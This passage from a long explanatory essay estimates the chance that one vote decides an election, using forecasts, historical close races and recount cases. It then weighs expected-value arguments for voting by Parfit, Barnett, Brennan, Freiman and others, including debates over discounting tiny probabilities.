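| Minnesota, 2016 | 9% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| California, 2016 | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |

The two rows for New Hampshire differ by a factor of ten, though the method is the same. A tie in the state was less than twice as likely in 2016 as in 2008, so most of the difference comes from the chance that its electoral votes would decide the election. New Hampshire has so few that they can do so only when the rest of the country is almost evenly split. That was much less likely in late October 2008, when Obama had a comfortable lead, than on the eve of the 2016 election.

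States in the same year also differ in how likely they are to be tied if they are critical. In 2016, Minnesota was more than twice as likely as New Hampshire to be critical, but 25 times less likely to be tied if it was critical. A tie was less likely in Minnesota partly because far more people vote there and partly because Clinton was further ahead.

The estimates also depend on the date of the forecast. The 1992 forecast gave Bill Clinton 51.5% of the national two-party vote with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, a wide curve with its peak near 50%. A forecast from the final week is narrower, which raises the chance of a tie in an even state and lowers it in one where a candidate leads. The 1992 figures are also defined differently from the later ones. They give the chance that a vote makes or breaks a tie in the state, and the later figures halve that chance, so 1 in 10 million in 1992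 is comparable to 1 in 20 million in the later figures.

A forecast can be used to estimate the chance that one vote is decisive, even if nobody has calculated the chance of a tie. In the summer of 2024, Silver's model had Kamala Harris winning the Electoral College in 19,081 of 40,000 simulations, or 47.7%. To estimate how much a running mate from Pennsylvania would help her, Silver added one percentage point to her margin in that state and changed nothing else. Her chance rose to 49.6%. One point in Pennsylvania is about 68,000 votes, so each vote added about 1 in 3.6 million to her chance of winning. Silver also rated a vote in Pennsylvania as 8.2 times as valuable as the average American vote, which puts the national average near 1 in 30 million, twice the chance estimated for 2008.

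The 2020 election was more like 2008, because one candidate was well ahead. The Economist's final forecast gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning the Electoral College. Under a normal curve, a 3% chance for the underdog puts the tipping point 1.9 standard deviations from the centre, where the curve is about a sixth as high as at its peak. If the forecast had been as wide as Silver's in 2024, a vote in Pennsylvania would have had roughly a 1 in 20 million chance of being decisive. The chance was probably somewhat higher, because a forecast on the eve of an election is narrower. This estimate is crude and could be off by a factor of a few.

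The forecasters had doubts about the part of the curve that this estimate depends on. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, written when the model gave Biden a 95% chance of winning the Electoral College and an over 99% chance of winning the popular vote, they ask whether those numbers are too close to 100% and answer "Maybe". If Trump's chance was 10% rather than 3%, then by the same reasoning a vote was about 2.5 times as likely to be decisive.

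About 43,000 more votes for Trump in 2020, spread in the right way over Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, would have tied the Electoral College. Nobody knew beforehand that the total would be so small or which three states would make it up, so the figure doesn't mean that each vote in a swing state had a 1 in 43,000 chance of mattering. In 2016, New Hampshire and Colorado were at the top of Kremp's list, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

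### What past results show

All these estimates depend on forecasts. Counting actual ties would be a check that doesn't, and although there have been too few presidential elections for this, there have been many legislative ones. Mulligan and Hunter examined 16,577 contested elections to the US House of Representatives between 1898 and 1992, and 40,036 to state legislatures between 1968 and 1989.

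"The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote" reports one House election with an official margin of a single vote, in New York in 1910, and none that ended in a tie. Among state elections, it reports two ties and seven one-vote wins. It counts a vote as decisive if it was cast in a tie or for the winner of a one-vote race. By this measure, about one in 100,000 votes cast in House elections was decisive, and about one in 15,000 in state elections.

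Mulligan and Hunter also compared elections of different sizes. Except in House elections with fewer than about 40,000 votes, the frequency of one-vote margins was inversely proportional to the number of votes cast, as the density formula implies if forecasts are no more precise for large electorates than for small ones. They put the chance that a given vote is decisive at about 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of votes cast, or 1 in 10,000 in an election with 20,000 voters. The chance is higher in a competitive race, because this figure is an average over all contested races, and half of the House races had margins above 22 percentage points.

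Ten elections are a small sample, but near misses provide more data. Suppose we know only that the margin in a race was under 100 votes. It could have been anything from 99 votes one way to 99 votes the other, which makes 199 possibilities. One more vote for a given candidate would have mattered in two of them, when the candidate was level or one behind. If the possibilities are equally likely, the chance that the vote would have mattered is 2 in 199, or about one in a hundred, so the race counts as a hundredth of a decisive one. The 1998 paper by Gelman and colleagues lists the close races among 20,597 House elections from 1900 to 1992. The last column of the table is the number of races divided by the margin cutoff.

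| Margin | Number of races | Equivalent number of decisive races |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 votes | 6 | 0.60 |
| Under 100 votes | 49 | 0.49 |
| Under 500 votes | 293 | 0.59 |
| Under 1,000 votes | 585 | 0.59 |

All four cutoffs give an expected total of about 0.5 decisive races in 93 years of House elections, or about a 1 in 40,000 chance that a vote in a randomly chosen race is decisive. The estimates in the last column barely change with the cutoff. They would change more if margins near zero were much rarer or much more common than margins of several hundred.

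Gelman and colleagues also estimate an upper limit on the chance of casting the decisive vote. They find it hard to imagine forecasting any election with a standard error below 2% of the vote. A normal forecast distribution with that standard error, centered on 50%, gives a chance of 20/*N*. For a House race with 200,000 voters, this is 1 in 10,000.

They also make a rough count for presidential elections. In their data, which start in 1948, 18% of state results fell between 48% and 52%, and in two of the eleven elections up to 1988 a switch of 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner. For a state with 10 electoral votes and two million voters, these frequencies imply a chance of about 1 in 25 million. This estimate averages over close years and landslides and agrees reasonably well with the forecast-based figures, but eleven elections are too few to make it more precise.

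### Ties and one-vote wins

Decisive votes tend to be messier in practice than the definition suggests. In the 1985 election in Nunawading, on which control of Victoria's upper house depended, Labor's Bob Ives and the Liberal Rosemary Varty each received 54,821 votes. The returning officer broke the tie by drawing Ives's name from a ballot box. That result did not stand, and Varty won the by-election that followed. Victorian Collections' *Cattlemen swing Vic by-election* (1985) describes how a small group of mountain cattlemen used the by-election to fight for their grazing leases.

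A more recent case is the Canadian federal election of 28 April 2025 in Terrebonne, a district near Montreal. Officials first declared the Liberal Tatiana Auguste the winner, but when they checked the figures, Nathalie Sinclair-Desgagné of the Bloc Québécois was 44 votes ahead. JURIST's *Canada Supreme Court invalidates the result in the Montreal-area riding of Terrebonne* explains that Canadian law requires a judicial recount if the gap is below 0.1% of the valid votes. According to the radio station CKOM, the recount ended on 10 May with 23,352 votes for Auguste, one more than for Sinclair-Desgagné.

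Global News then reported that the post had returned a Bloc supporter's mail-in ballot to her because of an addressing error by Elections Canada. Her vote would have tied the result. Sinclair-Desgagné went to court and lost in Quebec, but a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada's judges annulled the election on 13 February 2026, according to the court's *Case information*. Auguste won the April by-election by more than 700 votes, Global News reported. Each of the 23,352 votes for Auguste in the first election had been decisive, but it secured her only nine months in the seat before the judgment.

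Mulligan and Hunter found similar stories in newspaper reports on their ten closest elections. Only five of the ten official results stood after later counts. In the New York race of 1910, the candidates were tied until a recount found an arithmetic error that put one of them one vote ahead. He then reported five more votes for himself, which made the margin six. In a 1978 North Dakota state senate race, one recount gave a candidate a one-vote win, but another recount 25 days after the election gave the other candidate a six-vote win and eventually the seat.

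### Recounts, courts and the blurred threshold

Stories like these strengthen the objection that lawyers and judges, rather than single votes, decide the closest elections. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush's official margin was 537 votes out of nearly six million, and the US Supreme Court stopped the recount. It seems very unlikely that a margin of 536 would have led to a different president.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi answer the objection with a short proof in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). Let *W*(*m*) be the chance that a candidate takes office when the candidate's true margin is *m* votes. If the exact count always decided the election, *W* would be 0 for every negative margin, ½ at zero and 1 for every positive margin. With recounts and lawsuits, *W* rises from 0 to 1 over a range of margins. In the made-up case below, the dispute covers only a few votes.

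| Candidate's margin without the extra vote | Gain from one vote if the exact count decides | Gain from one vote if close results go to court |
|---|---|---|
| 3 behind | 0 | 10 points |
| 2 behind | 0 | 20 points |
| 1 behind | 50 points | 20 points |
| Level | 50 points | 30 points |
| 1 ahead | 0 | 15 points |
| 2 ahead | 0 | 5 points |
| Total | 100 points | 100 points |

Both columns add up to 100 because in both the candidate's chance goes from 0 to 100% as the margin grows. Disputes can only change how the increase divides into steps. The voter doesn't know which row will apply. If each row has the same probability *p*, the expected gain from voting is *p* times the total, and this comes to *p* in either column. In symbols, the gain is

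Σ *p*(*m*) × [*W*(*m* + 1) − *W*(*m*)] ≈ *p* × (1 − 0) = *p*

where the sum runs over all margins. Every value of *W* except the last and the first cancels.

For Florida, suppose that lawyers could dispute any result from 500 votes behind to 500 votes ahead, and that a candidate's chance of winning rose evenly across that range. One vote would then change that chance by a tenth of a percentage point at each of 1,000 margins. This is a thousandth of the effect of a vote that settles the election outright, but the result is 1,000 times as likely to land somewhere in the range as on any one margin in it, so the expected gain is the same. The sceptic is right that a margin of 536 would almost certainly have produced the same president as 537, but the calculation requires only that one vote slightly change the probability.

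One of the proof's two assumptions is that the forecast is roughly flat across the disputed range. In Florida, 1,000 votes are less than 0.02% of the total, which is too small a range for any forecast curve to change noticeably. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi's example is much less favourable to the assumption. In it, any result within half a percentage point of 50% is disputed, and the forecast is accurate to two points. Even then, in an even race, a normal curve is only about 3% lower at the edge of the disputed range than in the middle.

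The other assumption is that a candidate who is far enough behind always loses and one who is far enough ahead always wins. In between, each extra vote can change the chance of winning by any amount. The changes needn't be symmetrical, so it doesn't matter if a court leans towards one party, and they can be abrupt. Under the Canadian rule, one vote can remove the automatic recount by moving a lead from just below a thousandth of the valid votes to just above it, even though the candidates are dozens of votes away from a tie.

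Because later counts often changed official ones, Mulligan and Hunter suggest that a vote's chance of being decisive may be closer to 1/*N* than to 2/*N* if only the last count matters. But the lower figure covers only votes that made or broke a tie in the last count. As they point out, a vote can also matter by triggering a recount that changes the winner. With those votes included, there is no reason to think that recounts halve the chance.

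Fraud is harder to account for. A commenter on Gelman's 2016 post argues that cheats would step in whenever a result was close and push it away from a tie, making results within 5,000 votes of a tie a thousand times rarer. Gelman replies that a 1 in 1,000 chance of something like hacking would reduce a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive to 0.999 in a million, or perhaps 0.9 in a million if hacking is likelier in close races.

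That reply assumes cheating is rare, but the proof suggests another reply that doesn't. If cheats are certain to act and can add up to 5,000 votes to their side, their candidate wins when 4,000 honest votes behind and loses when 6,000 behind. Somewhere around 5,000, then, one more honest vote against their candidate stops them from changing the winner. In a large electorate, the forecast probability of a result at this new threshold is about the same as at the old one. The chance of casting the decisive vote falls to zero only if the cheats can overturn any result.

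## Multiplying the chance by the stakes

A public-spirited voter multiplies the chance of being decisive, *d*, by the stakes, *B*. Since *B* equals the average benefit per person, *b*, times the number of citizens, *N*, one vote is worth

*d* × *N* × *b*

with an extra factor of one half if the figure for *d* doesn't already include it.

A vote's expected benefit is *d* × *N* times what the average citizen would gain from the better candidate. In Edlin and colleagues' example, with three million citizens and a 1 in 120,000 chance of casting the decisive vote, *d* × *N* is 25, so voting does as much good, in expectation, as giving 25 people that gain. At $10 each, this comes to the $250 they calculated.

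### Why the size of the electorate cancels

Suppose the country in that example were ten times as large, with ten million voters and 30 million citizens. If the forecast is no more precise than before, the chance of swinging the result falls to 1 in 1.2 million. The total benefit rises from $30 million to $300 million, so the vote is still worth $250. The selfish voter's expected gain falls from eight cents to less than one cent.

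The density formula puts the chance of a tie among *n* voters at about *f*(½)/*n*, so with the half for ties a vote is worth

½ × *f*(½) × (*N*/*n*) × *b*

The expected benefit of a vote depends on how close the race is, how much the average person gains, and the ratio of citizens to voters. The size of the country matters only through that ratio, which was three in both versions of the example.

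Whether *n* cancels depends on the forecast. If votes were tosses of a fair coin, the chance would fall only as 1/√*n*, and a vote would be worth about three times as much in the larger country. With a slightly biased coin, it would be worth practically nothing in either. Even when *n* cancels, *b* is rarely the same for a town council as for a national government. A vote can therefore be worth more in a national election, but only because national governments do more to each person.

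Ord calls a 1 in *n* chance roughly the threshold at which a vote's benefit to the community can justify casting it. At that chance, a vote is worth about as much as the average citizen would gain from the better candidate winning, so the voter need only ask whether that gain is greater than the burden of voting.

### Parfit's version

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this calculation long before there were detailed forecasts from which to estimate the chance. In *Correspondence*, a letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Parfit (1981) replied to the claim, made in two essays, that utilitarians should ignore very small chances. He credited the reply to Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) and took his figure for the chance, 1 in 100 million, from Riker and Ordeshook. He repeated the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he applied the figure only to voters in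 large states that could go either way.

Parfit calls the candidates Superior and Inferior. Some Americans would be worse off under Superior, so he subtracts their losses from everyone else's gains and divides by the population to get the average net benefit. With 200 million Americans and a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit of a vote is twice that average. Voting is therefore worth it if the average net benefit is more than half of what the vote costs. If voting costs $30 in time and travel, Superior has to be worth more than $15 to the average American, which Parfit thinks only someone "pretty cynical" would doubt.

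Parfit's estimate of the chance was low for the voters he had in mind, since the 2008 estimate for the closest states is about ten times higher, but it was far too high for voters in safe states. For simplicity, he also leaves out effects on people in other countries. Counting them could make a vote worth much more, or make it do more harm than good if the candidate would help Americans at foreigners' expense.

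### Voters who care about others

Edlin and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why people vote. In their model, a voter's benefit from the right result has a personal part and a social part:

*B*self + α × *N* × *b*

Here *B*self is the voter's own gain and α is the weight the voter gives to a stranger's gain compared with their own. Setting α to 1 gives the $250 in the example. A voter who cares a tenth as much about a stranger would value the same vote at $25, and one who cares a thousandth as much would value it at 25 cents and stay at home. The argument therefore works for some people who care less about strangers than about themselves, but it requires more concern for strangers than many people show when they spend their own money.

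Self-interest adds very little to the value of a vote in a large election. If everyone, including the voter, stands to gain $10, the personal part of that value is less than a hundredth of a cent. The social part is 300,000 times larger, even at a weight of one tenth.

The model also predicts reasonable turnout. If fewer people vote, each vote is more likely to be decisive while the result still affects just as many people, so voting becomes more worthwhile and some people start voting again. Selfish voters respond to the same incentive, but only once turnout has almost collapsed. Edlin and colleagues add that in surveys, people's choice of candidate tends to follow their view of what is good for the country more than their own finances. This is evidence that voters consider others when choosing a candidate, but it doesn't establish that concern for others is why they vote.

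In the discussion below *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman limits his case for voting to people who care about others and face a high-stakes election that they expect to be close.

### How much the average citizen gains

Barnett turns the argument into two conditions that together guarantee that voting is worth its cost. The chances condition is that *d* is at least 1/*N*. The stakes condition is that the average benefit is more than twice the cost of voting, or *b* > 2*c*. If both hold, then

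½ × *d* × *N* × *b* ≥ ½ × *b* > *c*

Parfit required an average benefit of only half the cost, a quarter of what Barnett requires. Parfit uses a chance of 2/*N* instead of 1/*N*, which accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two comes from Barnett's halving for ties, which Parfit doesn't apply.

Barnett doesn't think the stakes condition always holds. The candidates may have similar platforms, or one may help rural voters about as much as the other helps urban voters. *B* counts only the net benefit, so an election can matter a great deal to both sides and still have small stakes in this sense. But he thinks the condition often holds, and his simple example is a referendum on a large tax cut for every household earning less than the median income. About half the population would gain substantially, so the average benefit would be high if the policy had few downsides.

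His other examples are about national government. Estimates of the cost of the US military operations in Iraq and Afghanistan after September 2001 range from $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion, or more than $4,000 per citizen even at the low end. The federal government collects over $3 trillion a year in taxes, or about $10,000 per citizen. If one candidate would spend that money 5% more efficiently than the other, the difference would be $500 per citizen.

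Neither figure measures the difference between two actual candidates. The wars count towards *b* only to the extent that the other candidate would have avoided them. If there was a one in ten chance of that, the $4,000 shrinks to $400, and any benefits of the wars would reduce it further. Barnett assumes the 5%. It seems high, because a president shares control of the budget with Congress, but the $500 covers only one year of revenue in a four-year term.

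The stakes of an election depend on how much more good one party would do with public money than the other, not just on how much money is spent. A reader commenting on Bet On It's *A Quick Argument Against Voting* multiplies a one in a million chance of changing the British government by £100 billion of spending and values the vote at £100,000. That would be right only if the money did no good under the other party. If it did 5% less good under that party, the vote would be worth £5,000.

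In his 2004 example, Brennan assumes that the better candidate is worth $33 billion to the public. Under his coin-toss model, a vote for her is worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett keeps the $33 billion but sets the chance of casting the decisive vote at one divided by the 122 million voters, and gets about $135.

### A vote in dollars

At Barnett's $500 per citizen, the total benefit for a country of 330 million citizens is $165 billion. With a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive, the average in 2008, one vote is worth about $2,750. Barnett's convention for ties would halve this to $1,375, but Gelman and colleagues' estimate of the chance already includes that halving, so $2,750 is the right figure here.

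The average combines states with very different values. The last column of the table gives the smallest average benefit that would cover a voting cost of $30.

| Voter | Chance of deciding the election | Average benefits per vote | Value if *b* is $500 | Smallest *b* that covers $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing state, 2008 | 1 in 10 million | 33 | $16,500 | $0.91 |
| US average, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | 5.5 | $2,750 | $5.45 |
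| Large safe state, 2008 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.33 | $165 | $91 |
| California, 2016 | 1 in 7 billion | 0.05 | $24 | $636 |

In a swing state, the case hardly depends on Barnett's 5%, because a difference in efficiency of one part in 10,000 for one year would be enough. In a large safe state, the difference would have to be almost 1%, and in California in 2016 even the full $500 would not have covered the cost. The estimated chances of casting the decisive vote are also least reliable for safe states. These figures cover only the presidential race, and the same ballot may include a closer local race.

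Figures like these can support three different conclusions.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Voting has positive expected value | The vote has some chance of being decisive, and the voter's choice is better for the public on average than the alternative |
| Voting is worth its cost | The expected benefit is also larger than the time and money spent |
| Voting is the best use of the time | The expected benefit is also larger than the good the voter could do with that time in any other way |

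Parfit, Edlin and colleagues, and Barnett address whether voting is worth its cost. Barnett concedes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, a rational act has to beat every alternative, but he compares voting only with abstaining because he says those are the options most people have in mind. Whether a vote that is worth its cost is also the best use of the time depends on what the cost includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* points out that voting has an opportunity cost, since the same hours could go to paid work, a soup kitchen or video games. If *c* includes all the good that the best of these would do, a vote that is worth its cost is also the best use of the time.

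### Voters who may be wrong

Members of the effective altruism movement try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give, and some recommend voting on these grounds. *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of flipping a national election from a competitive district at between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million, and weighs this against the impact governments have on the world.

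Brennan and the philosopher Christopher Freiman object in *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism* (2023). Part of their case is that voters may misjudge which candidate is better, in which case a decisive vote does harm. Let *q* be the probability that the voter has picked the better candidate. If the stakes are the same size either way, the expected value of the vote is

*q* × *dB* − (1 − *q*) × *dB* = (2*q* − 1) × *dB*

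A voter who is 60% likely to be right keeps only a fifth of the value.

| Chance of being right | Share of the value kept | Swing state | US average | Large safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | $13,200 | $2,200 | $132 |
| 75% | 50% | $8,250 | $1,375 | $83 |
| 60% | 20% | $3,300 | $550 | $33 |
| 50% | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | −20% | −$3,300 | −$550 | −$33 |

In a swing state, a voter who does slightly better than guessing can cover a $30 cost. In a large safe state, a voter needs to choose correctly about 59% of the time to cover the same cost. If a voter is right less than 50% of the time, a higher chance of being decisive increases the expected harm of their vote.

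Brennan thinks most voters have close to a 50% chance of picking the better candidate. In a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), he argues that people mostly attach themselves to a party for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and that they should think themselves as likely to do harm as good. Close elections give some support to this. If one candidate is better for the public, about half of the voters in an even race are backing the wrong one, and these are the races in which votes matter most. A voter who claims to be right 75% of the time is claiming to be much better than average, and needs some reason to believe it.

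The formula is inaccurate when the loss from being wrong differs from the gain from being right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a candidate is better by $500 per person and a 40% chance that she is worse by $100. The expected benefit is $260 per person, which is over half of the $500 rather than the fifth that the formula gives. If the two amounts are swapped, the expected benefit is −$140, so voting for her does harm on average even though she is probably the better candidate. A voter should therefore average over the possible differences, but shouldn't apply the correction again if the figure for *b* is already such an average.

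Barnett replies, also in a footnote, that whether voting is rational given what voters actually believe is a different question from whether it is rational given what they ought to believe. He imagines Charlie, who believes that his candidate is the messiah and that his own vote has a 50% chance of tipping the election. Voting has positive expected value given Charlie's beliefs, but we can't infer from this whether voting is worthwhile. Barnett is interested in the second question, so he assumes a well-informed voter.

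This makes his conclusion compatible with Brennan's view of most actual voters, as Barnett suggests, but also narrower than his paper's title implies. What someone ought to believe depends on their evidence, and a person who has read little about the candidates may have evidence that supports at most 52% confidence. Barnett's argument still applies to that person, but their vote loses most of its expected value.

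Brennan also complains that effective altruists measure charities carefully but guess at the difference between candidates, even though a lot of research finds that parties have little effect on policy. The guess needn't be precise in a swing state, where a difference of 91 cents per person is enough. But the voter still has to know which candidate is better, which is harder when the candidates barely differ.

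He then asks whether, if a vote for a Democrat is like donating $5,000 to charity, a vote for a Republican is like stealing $5,000. Assuming the Democrat is better, it is like stealing in its expected effect, even if not in blame. This is a good reason not to urge people to vote regardless of whom they support, because the extra votes may cancel out. A well-informed voter still has reason to vote, because staying home would leave an opposing vote uncancelled.

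Brennan concedes in the same post that telling effective altruists to vote is probably useful, given who hears the message, even though no single vote counts as effective altruism. The forecast curve is almost flat across a few thousand votes, so a thousand extra votes for one candidate have about a thousand times the effect of one. If the thousand votes do good on average, each does about a thousandth of that good. Brennan's concession therefore implies, though he doesn't seem to notice, that the individual votes are worth something. He can still say that each voter had something better to do.

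### Other uses of the time

In a guest post on Bet On It, Freiman considers what else a voter could do. He imagines a driver on the way to the polls who sees a ball hit a child in the eye. Only a trip to the hospital will save her sight, but taking her would mean missing the vote. The driver should obviously take her. Freiman argues that everyone faces this choice at each election, because they could instead work overtime during the few hours it takes to research and cast a vote. That could earn them $50, enough for the Seva Foundation, an eye-care charity, to prevent one person from going blind. He thinks skipping the vote and donating more is better than voting and also donating.

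Comparing Freiman's $50 donation with the votes in the tables requires a common unit, because a dollar spent on preventing blindness in a poor country does far more good than a dollar given to the average American. If it does 100 times as much good, the donation is equivalent to $5,000 spread among Americans. That is better than the average vote, even one cast with perfect judgement. It is also better than a swing-state vote from someone who is 60% likely to be right, but worse than one from someone who is 75% likely to be right. The multiplier of 100 is only an assumption, and at 20 the donation would do less good than either swing-state vote.

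Brennan goes further in an op-ed on the website of GISME, a research institute at Georgetown University. He says that people who work on Election Day and donate their pay will do thousands of times more good than any voter. With the same multiplier, donating a day's pay of $200 does $20,000 worth of good, only slightly more than a well-informed swing-state vote does given Barnett's figure for the stakes. For the donation to do even a thousand times more good than that vote, the better candidate's average benefit per person would have to be about 60 cents or less. Brennan also compares voting to donating a Powerball ticket, which will almost certainly achieve nothing. The comparison leaves out the size of the prize. A one-in-a-billion chance of $165 billion is worth $165.

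The trade also has to be one that people can and would make. Many people can't earn an extra hour's wages by skipping the polls, and one of Freiman's readers asks whether he actually worked overtime for charity on the last election day or just didn't vote. For someone who would otherwise have watched television, the donation they could have made doesn't affect whether voting was better than what they would have done, but it does count against calling the vote the most good they could do.

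Freiman replies to another part of this defence, that voting takes only an hour. In his book *Why It's OK to Ignore Politics*, quoted by Econlib, he compares voting to the SAT, the American college admissions test, which takes a few hours to sit but years of preparation to answer well. He is right about the total time, but most of that preparation is already done by election day and served other purposes too. A voter can still decide how much more to read. Going from 60% to 75% accuracy adds $825 to the value of the average vote and almost $5,000 to one in a swing state, easily enough to justify ten hours of reading at $30 an hour. In a large safe state it adds about $50, too little to justify two hours.

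Freiman gives a more general version in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025). Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and the community is building a fence to keep others out. A volunteer can work as a lifeguard and save several children, or help with the fence, where one more builder would make no difference because there will be either more than enough or too few. Freiman says it would be wrong to choose the fence. He leaves open how much of their time people owe to others, but argues that whatever they give should go where it does the most good. For the same reason, he thinks it is wrong to make an inconsequential contribution to politics instead of giving to an effective charity.

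The verdict on the lake is hard to dispute, but Freiman has stipulated that one more builder makes no difference. A vote has a small chance of making a very large difference. If the fence would save 10,000 children, and there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would fail without one more builder, joining the builders would save ten children in expectation and could be the better choice. Freiman reasons similarly about donors who pledge money to a campaign that succeeds only if pledges reach a threshold. He says they should give as the total gets close, because the rising chance of reaching the threshold is worth more than saving one life.

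Freiman also accepts that political action is sometimes the most good a person can do, and suggests funding for pandemic prevention as a promising cause. In a footnote he cites work on swing-state voting by Barnett and by Edlin and colleagues, along with his own reply with Brennan. He therefore disagrees with them mostly about the numbers, and he is right about those for a voter in a safe state.

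None of this makes voting a duty. Brennan and Freiman (2025), in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, argue that a duty to vote can't rest on a general goal such as helping others, because people can meet that goal in other ways. Someone who defends voting by its expected value can accept this, since they judge voting against every other way of doing good.

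## Whether a one-in-a-million chance can be ignored

Someone could accept all these numbers and still think them a silly reason to vote, on the grounds that a rational person should treat a 1 in 60 million chance as zero, whatever the stakes. Barnett sometimes feels this way when he votes, thinking, "That is just not going to happen, period." He replies that voting would still have positive expected value, a claim few philosophers had accepted, and that anyone who rejects expected value for small chances needs another rule for them.

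The sceptic has a good reason to want a rule other than maximising expected value. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a stranger offers someone a 99.9% chance of ten more years of happy life, and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, then a thousand years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of survival by only a thousandth, so it raises the expected number of years. But after 50,000 trades the chance of survival is below 1 in 10²¹, and a person who has accepted them all almost certainly dies immediately. Stopping after ten trades would have given them a more than 99% chance of living ten billion years.

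### Pascal's mugging

In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a single choice is enough to cause the same trouble. The paper is a short dialogue about a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named in a blog post two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance of that at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal refuses again because he doubts the man has that much money.

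The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal hardly believes him, but he does name a figure. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

Pascal expects to gain 100 days for the price of one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

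His mistake may be to assign the same probability to every promise. When the offer was in money, he believed the larger promise less. If his doubts always grew at least as fast as the promises, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. But he would need a reason to think his doubts should grow that fast, and the fact that a larger promise sounds less likely doesn't establish how much less likely it is.

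### Treating small chances as zero

A blunter defence is to treat every chance below some threshold as zero. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends this however large the prize. As *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts, Monton calls the rule Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to deal with the St. Petersburg game.

In that game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, then ⅛ × $8). Since there is no limit to the number of tosses, the expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

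Monton would pay $50 to play the game, and Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains how his threshold follows from that price. The game is worth $50 if the player counts only games that end within 50 tosses, so Monton must count a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰ and ignore a chance of 1 in 2⁵¹. His threshold is therefore roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion. Two 18th-century thinkers, Buffon and Condorcet, set theirs far higher, as Petra Kosonen explains in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*.

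| Threshold | Where it comes from | Swing-state vote in 2008 (1 in 10 million) | Bostrom's mugger (1 in 10 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | A similar everyday risk | Ignore | Ignore |
| Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion | The $50 he would pay for the St. Petersburg game | Count | Ignore |

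Monton's threshold therefore doesn't justify ignoring the chance that a vote is decisive, since even the fat-tailed estimate for the District of Columbia in 2008, 1 in 500 billion, is well above it. Kosonen adds that Monton lets the threshold vary from person to person, within reason, so a sceptic could accept Monton's reasons and choose a higher threshold.

One of those reasons is that people live only once. A bet with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 million and a $10 loss otherwise has an expected value of $990.01, a cent more than a certain $990. Someone who could take the bet millions of times should prefer it, because the wins would pay for the losses, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly just lose $10. Monton thinks people have good reason to avoid choices that will probably make their one life go badly, even when the expected value is high. This is a weak reason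 not to vote, since an hour in line won't make anyone's life go badly, but a stronger reason not to spend a whole career on a project that will almost certainly make no difference.

His other reason is that nobody can estimate very small chances well. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that a mugger will pay him $1 billion for his wallet. If he keeps the wallet, a second mugger might pay $2 billion for it. Keeping it is the better bet if the chance of that is above 1 in 2 billion. Pascal can't tell whether it is, and there are countless other remote possibilities that he hasn't thought of. Monton concludes that Pascal should ignore all such remote possibilities, including the muggers' offers.

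### Small chances that add up

Buffon's example shows the problem with a high threshold. A man of 56 may sensibly ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today. But if he faces that chance every day, he has about a 1 in 28 chance of dying within the year, and should have a will.

Parfit makes the same point about nuclear engineers. Suppose a reactor has many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. If the designers ignored chances that small, he says, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe. He doesn't specify the number of reactors or components, but the claim is true for plausible numbers. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, there would be a million of these chances every ten days. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 63% within ten days and 95% within a month.

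Parfit added the reactors after his 1981 letter, which considered only a chance that comes up once. In the letter, he allowed that an engineer might sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million risk of a single death, but said most people would want the engineer to worry about the same risk of a million deaths. That won't convince a committed discounter, who already disagrees with most people about this. The reactor case is better because the designers' rule leads to a result that the discounter doesn't want either. In the later book, Parfit also claims that when the stakes are very high "no chance, however small, should be ignored". His examples don't support a claim that strong, which would also require Pascal to pay the mugger.

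Someone who votes in 15 presidential elections, each time with a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive, has only about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever deciding one. A large group voting for the same candidate in one election has a much better chance, because their votes count toward the same total. In a 2008 swing state, 10,000 extra voters for one candidate had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing who became president.

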